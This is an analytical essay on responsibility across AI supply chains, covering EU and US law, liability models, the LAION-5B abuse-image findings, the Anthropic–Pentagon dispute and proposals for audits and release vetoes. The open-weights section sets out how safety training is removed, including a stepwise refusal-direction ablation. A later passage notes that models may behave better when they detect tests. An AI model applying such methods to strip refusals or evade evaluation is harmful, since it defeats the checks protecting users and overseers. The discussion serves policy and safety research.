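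Most of the duties fall on the integrator, which is the provider because it sells the product under its own name. It must look into where the training data came from and why it was originally collected, even though it did not take the photographs or train the model. If its supplier cannot answer these questions, the integrator should find another. The law could put pressure on the university indirectly, because companies would avoid datasets with poor records. Nobody can know whether this will work until the rules apply.

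The police force must use the product as instructed, have trained people oversee it, and assess its effect on people's rights. If the search leads to a wrongful arrest, the force may have to report a serious incident, since the Act's definition includes breaches of fundamental rights, but it can leave out sensitive operational data. No rule in the Act expressly requires anyone to tell either the company that trained the model or the university about the incident.

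The person arrested can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of the decision, but might not know about the search. Other deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Police follow a separate directive, as ai-act-law.eu notes, and it lets countries delay or withhold this information. The Act also gives the person no right to compensation, and each country decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

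If the same thing happened in December 2026, the company, the integrator and the police would not yet owe any of the high-risk duties. Only the bans, data protection law and national law would limit what they did.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Three states have passed laws about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and these laws focus on developers.

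| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Safety plan | Publish it | Publish it | Similar to the other two |
| Distinctive duty | Protect whistleblowers, report serious safety incidents within 15 days | Report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 |

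The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for developers, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois goes furthest on outside checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits. An auditor is closer to an accountability forum than a published safety plan is, because an auditor can question the developer and publish a judgement.

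California's law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It mainly concerns catastrophes, such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A face recognition model takes far less computation to train, and a wrongful arrest causes far less harm. Illinois's older biometric privacy act is more relevant to face recognition companies.

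The frontier laws largely leave out people who build datasets, companies that adapt a model, and organisations that use it. One advantage is that a large developer can't easily claim that the duty belongs to a customer. But a developer can follow its safety plan perfectly while a company further down the chain removes a safeguard or uses the model for something the developer never tested. Smaller developers have lighter duties or none, even if their models become nearly as capable.

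### Three ways to allocate responsibility

One principle, which lawyers associate with the American scholar Guido Calabresi, places liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Suppose an integrator could prevent a group of wrongful arrests by spending €50,000 on clear warnings about poor images, while police forces would have to spend €200,000 on training to prevent the same arrests. Making the integrator liable for the arrests gives it a reason to add the warnings.

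A court or legislature has to know these costs, but the parties who know them have an interest in exaggerating their own. Lawmakers may then place the duty on whoever is easiest to find, usually the company that deals with the customer. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warns that such companies, which may be small businesses, often lack the access or skill to fix a problem that began upstream. He recommends that regulators require information to flow in both directions, so that a company can report a fault to the supplier able to correct it.

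Under joint liability, an injured person can claim the full amount from any responsible party, which can then try to recover shares from the others. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive uses this approach when several companies are liable for the same damage from a defective product, including software. The person arrested would not have to work out whether the error began with the photographs, the model or the search screen. But the directive covers harms such as injury and damage to property, so the person could not use it to claim compensation for days lost in jail.

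Under joint liability, a party that bears little of the blame may have to pay for the whole loss. For example, the police might be 80% at fault for a loss of €300,000, the integrator 15% and the model's developer 5%. If the police are immune and the integrator is bankrupt, the developer pays €300,000 instead of €15,000. Fear of such bills could stop universities and volunteers from sharing useful work, while a rich company could insure itself.

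The third approach matches responsibility to what each party did. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, propose to consider each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. They would still hold the regulated user, such as a bank, primarily responsible. Their reason for looking further up the chain is that the user may be unable to see a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential or be unaware of it, or it may appear only when parts from several suppliers work together. (Microsoft, which supplies such parts, helped fund the work.)

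This is the fairest of the three to the parties, but a company that owes less because it knew less has a reason not to test its product or ask who uses it. Stanford did not track the use of its research materials, and the Michigan examiner did not look at the similarity scores. A court can respond by asking what a party should have known, but the answer depends on whether that party had a duty to find out. The AI Act creates such duties for providers, but not for the university that released the face images.

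A law could also combine these principles by letting the injured person claim from any responsible party, then making those parties divide the cost according to what they did and knew. The injured person would not have to work out each party's share of the blame, but this helps only if a court has power over at least one responsible party that can pay.

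## Which lessons hold for frontier AI models

Someone harmed by a frontier model could have even more parties to pursue than Robert Williams did. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 developers of large AI models, collected more than 13,000 public documents, and used software to extract the relationships those documents describe. Their map connects about 9,700 organisations, though more than half appear only once or twice, and it misses private deals. The map contains loops, so it is more a network than a chain. For example, a developer's customers may produce data that the developer uses to train its next model.

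| Link | What it can examine | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers, such as websites and firms that label data | Whether their own data is lawful and accurate | Future supplies, but not the use of existing copies |
| Training teams | What goes into the model, and how it behaves during training | A training run, if managers agree |
| Safety teams | Dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and ways around the safeguards | Usually nothing alone, because they advise the company's leaders |
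| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer lets them test or read | Nothing directly, but they can publish a warning |
| Cloud hosts | Security, and breaches of their own terms | Access through their service |
| Application builders | How the model behaves in their product | Their own product |
| Users, including companies and public agencies | Results in their own work | Their own use |

Only the developer's leaders can normally stop a release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in September 2024 that a committee of its board could also delay a release over safety concerns. This is a real check, but the committee is part of the company that wants to sell the model.

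Faults are also harder to trace in these models than in a face search. When a company trains someone else's model further on its own data, it is hard to separate the effects of that data from those of the original training (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, *AI Supply Chains*, 2025). Some of the company's data may already have been in the original training set without the company knowing, and this overlap can make the model overconfident about that material. Michigan's examiner could at least see that Williams was on one algorithm's list and missing from the other's.

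### LAION-5B

LAION-5B repeated much of the history of MS-Celeb-1M on a far larger scale. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with its accompanying text. Stability AI, which had helped fund the dataset, backed Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator trained on parts of it. LAION had advised against using the dataset for finished commercial products.

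Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) had already given a warning in *Multimodal Datasets*, which reported pornography, images of rape and racist slurs in a smaller predecessor. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported suspected child sexual abuse material in the larger dataset, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He took links to images that LAION's own software had scored as very likely to be unsafe and checked them with a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images, so he did not have to view them. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008.

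That is about one entry in 1.8 million. Someone who inspected 10,000 random images would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of seeing one, so a casual look would almost certainly have missed the problem. But the fingerprint services existed before 2022, and either LAION or a company training on the data could have arranged a check.

LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. It also published data that let people with older copies identify what to delete. Duke and Microsoft had offered nothing comparable when they withdrew their datasets.

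The clean-up could not change models already trained on the old version. Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless those models had safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a popular download site in August 2024, but other copies stayed online.

### What happens to open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion, then run and modify it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Licences tended to become more permissive from parent to descendant, often in violation of the original terms, and model descriptions tended to become shorter. The 18 code repositories that dropped Microsoft's non-commercial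 restriction were an early case of this common pattern.

Alibaba said in September 2025 that other people had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models. No developer could examine that many by hand, and nobody can count the versions people keep private.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has a model's parameters can also remove this safeguard by training the model further. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this for less than $200, after which the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

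Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, needed no further training:

1. Give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the lists of numbers that it computes internally.
2. Subtract the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Scale the result to length one and call it *r*.
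3. Remove that component from every internal list *h*, so that it becomes

   *h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*

The 13 models they tested then mostly stopped refusing. Someone can build this change into the parameters once and upload the result for others.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that further training on harmless data made models somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions. A company that adapts a model for customer service might therefore unknowingly pass on a less safe one. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how hard the newest open-weight models are to alter.

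Open weights have large benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study it without asking permission. Arditi's group could do its work only because the weights were public. But a developer who publishes weights should assume that some users will remove both the licence and the refusals.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

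In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep two limits on how one customer, the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), used its technology. The best public account of the facts is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which relies largely on evidence that neither side disputed.

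US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under looser terms than commercial customers. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

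On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

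In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

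The government's main argument is that it, not the supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This resembles the argument that computer scientists have no mandate to decide which tools the police may use, but it is stronger here because a refusal in the middle of an operation could endanger soldiers.

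The department also said it feared that Anthropic might interfere. Emil Michael, a senior official, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company for permission for any exception to the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

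Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the requests, alter the model or shut it down, so the court record does not support the fear of remote control. The two limits existed only in the contract, so the company could not have detected a breach. In this respect it was in the same position as Microsoft after researchers had downloaded MS-Celeb-1M.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Judge Rita Lin noted that Michael had emailed the company to say they were "very close" to an agreement on the day Anthropic received its designation letter. She also accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

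On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. That fear could apply to a future version, even though the company cannot change one already in use. One judge called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

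Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. The department was already about to finish moving its classified work to other models in September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

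The cases concern what the government may do to a company that refuses to allow AI surveillance of Americans. Neither court had to decide whether that surveillance would be acceptable. The cases matter to other developers because, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports, Anthropic argues that the September ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

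In this dispute, Anthropic identified a possible harm and refused to leave it to the customer, so its part was not a case of diffusion of responsibility. But its refusal alone could not prevent the harm. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the day the department broke with Anthropic.

### Where the comparison fails

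A developer that runs a model on its own or a partner's servers has much more control over how it is used than the creator of a dataset does. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Amodei says Anthropic has shut down Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks that used Claude. Nobody at Duke could have detected or stopped harmful uses of copies of its videos in this way.

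A developer's ability to monitor and block requests depends on how the customer receives the model. Anthropic's version for US national security agencies records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block any requests. Monitoring also intrudes on users, and a company can abuse it, as Clearview did when it used its access to police searches to stop officers from looking up a reporter.

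Control over the necessary hardware is also unusually concentrated. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for the most advanced AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. These companies could cut off a dangerous developer much more easily than thousands of websites could stop a face scraper. But the three cloud companies also develop and sell AI models, so they would sometimes be judging their own products or a competitor's.

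Concentration also spreads mistakes further. If a widely used model has a flaw, many applications inherit it, and their builders may not be able to fix it without changing supplier.

Some frontier models act as agents, carrying out tasks without a person approving each step. In the Michigan search, an examiner, a detective, a prosecutor and a magistrate all had a chance to spot a mistake before the arrest. A company that replaces several such people with an agent can't rely on a notice that the result is only a lead, because there may be no person to read it.

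Frontier developers also publish reports on the risks of their own models, a clear improvement on most of the face recognition chains. But these reports can still be inadequate. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in its *Review of the "Misalignment in High-Stakes Settings" Section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company did not intend.

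METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But it found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also read examples missing from the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did, which people who read only Anthropic's report could not have known.

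### Five proposals

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating people for it and preventing it. The proposals here mainly aim to prevent or halt harm, so an injured person would still need a way to claim compensation.

**Someone should be assigned to answer each question about harm.** FERET assigned nobody to find out how often a police officer would pick the wrong person from a list. Before release, a frontier developer could assign someone to answer a question such as "How much does this model help a user identify a stranger?" The customer would assign someone else to track mistakes in use.

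The salaries would be small compared with the cost of training a model. A bigger danger is that colleagues stop thinking about harm once it is somebody else's job, as happened to the engineer whose team left her all the release paperwork. The person with that job therefore needs access to the test results and the right to report to the people who decide on the release.

The evidence for this is indirect. In the 1968 seizure experiment, students who thought they alone could help were much more likely to act quickly, but nobody appears to have tested whether naming owners in AI companies has a similar effect. The proposal is easy enough to try anyway.

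**Conditions need to survive copying.** Microsoft's licence failed because people passed on models without its terms, and the Hugging Face study suggests that a better-written licence would often be lost the same way. Licences still help against large companies, which have lawyers and something to lose. Enforcing them against thousands of anonymous users would cost far more, and strict terms would also discourage harmless research.

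Some protections can be built into a model and passed on with it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data before training a set of models. These filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, much longer than models with ordinary safeguards. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a request.

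This is good evidence for withholding specialised knowledge. The same approach is less promising for preventing surveillance, because a model uses the same abilities to combine someone's travel and browsing records as it does to organise a company's accounts. Developers can't remove those abilities without making the model useless for ordinary work.

**Developers should keep records of downstream use.** Duke said it had no way of knowing who had used its videos, and Harvey had to reconstruct the list from published papers. With a register of major customers and derivatives, a developer could warn downstream users about a flaw, and those users could report problems to the developer. Cen and colleagues found thousands of such relationships in public documents, but those documents don't include the private contracts that may matter most.

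The register would need staff and could expose confidential business information or the identities of vulnerable users. It could reasonably cover organisations that build products for other people and leave out individuals who download a model for themselves.

Records are also of little use if nobody reads them. The University of Washington kept a list of who had requested MegaFace, but approved a reporter's request within a minute. LAION's re-release is a better precedent, because it gave people with old copies a practical way to correct them.

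**Letting outsiders audit the model** has the strongest evidence of the five lessons. After Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, the three companies they named greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. METR's review is more recent evidence that an outsider with access to confidential material can find weaknesses missing from the public report.

Audits are expensive, there are few qualified auditors, and they may have to see information that would help a competitor or an attacker. Auditors also usually depend on the developer for access, so an auditor who is too critical may not get access again. A legal right of access, like the one needed for Illinois's annual audits, would reduce that dependence.

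As with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a perfect score on a test of a frontier model doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that completes 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous failure could still fail about once in 1,000 tasks, which would mean 10,000 failures over ten million similar tasks. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may also behave better in tests. An audit is therefore better at showing that a model has a serious problem than at showing that it has none.

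**Someone should have the power to stop a release.** The Detroit officers who questioned Williams realised that they had the wrong man but had no authority to release him. A safety team that can only advise is in a similar position if the company's leaders ignore it. The company could instead let the head of the team delay a model's release for a fixed period. Only the board could overrule the delay, and it would have to give its reasons in writing.

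A delay costs the developer money and keeps a useful model from people who would benefit from it. Google's decision to withhold its face search tool shows that holding back a product can work for years, but Clearview shows that a competitor can eventually release a similar one. The power to stop an open-weight model has to be used before release, because nobody can recall every copy.

The power to stop a model's use is most contentious once a government depends on the model. A supplier that could switch it off during a military operation would have the veto the Pentagon feared, while an agency that can punish a supplier for refusing has little reason to listen to its objections. A court could decide whether a disputed surveillance programme may continue, as European courts already do for some live face recognition. But the court would need to know about the programme, and even Anthropic could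 not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.
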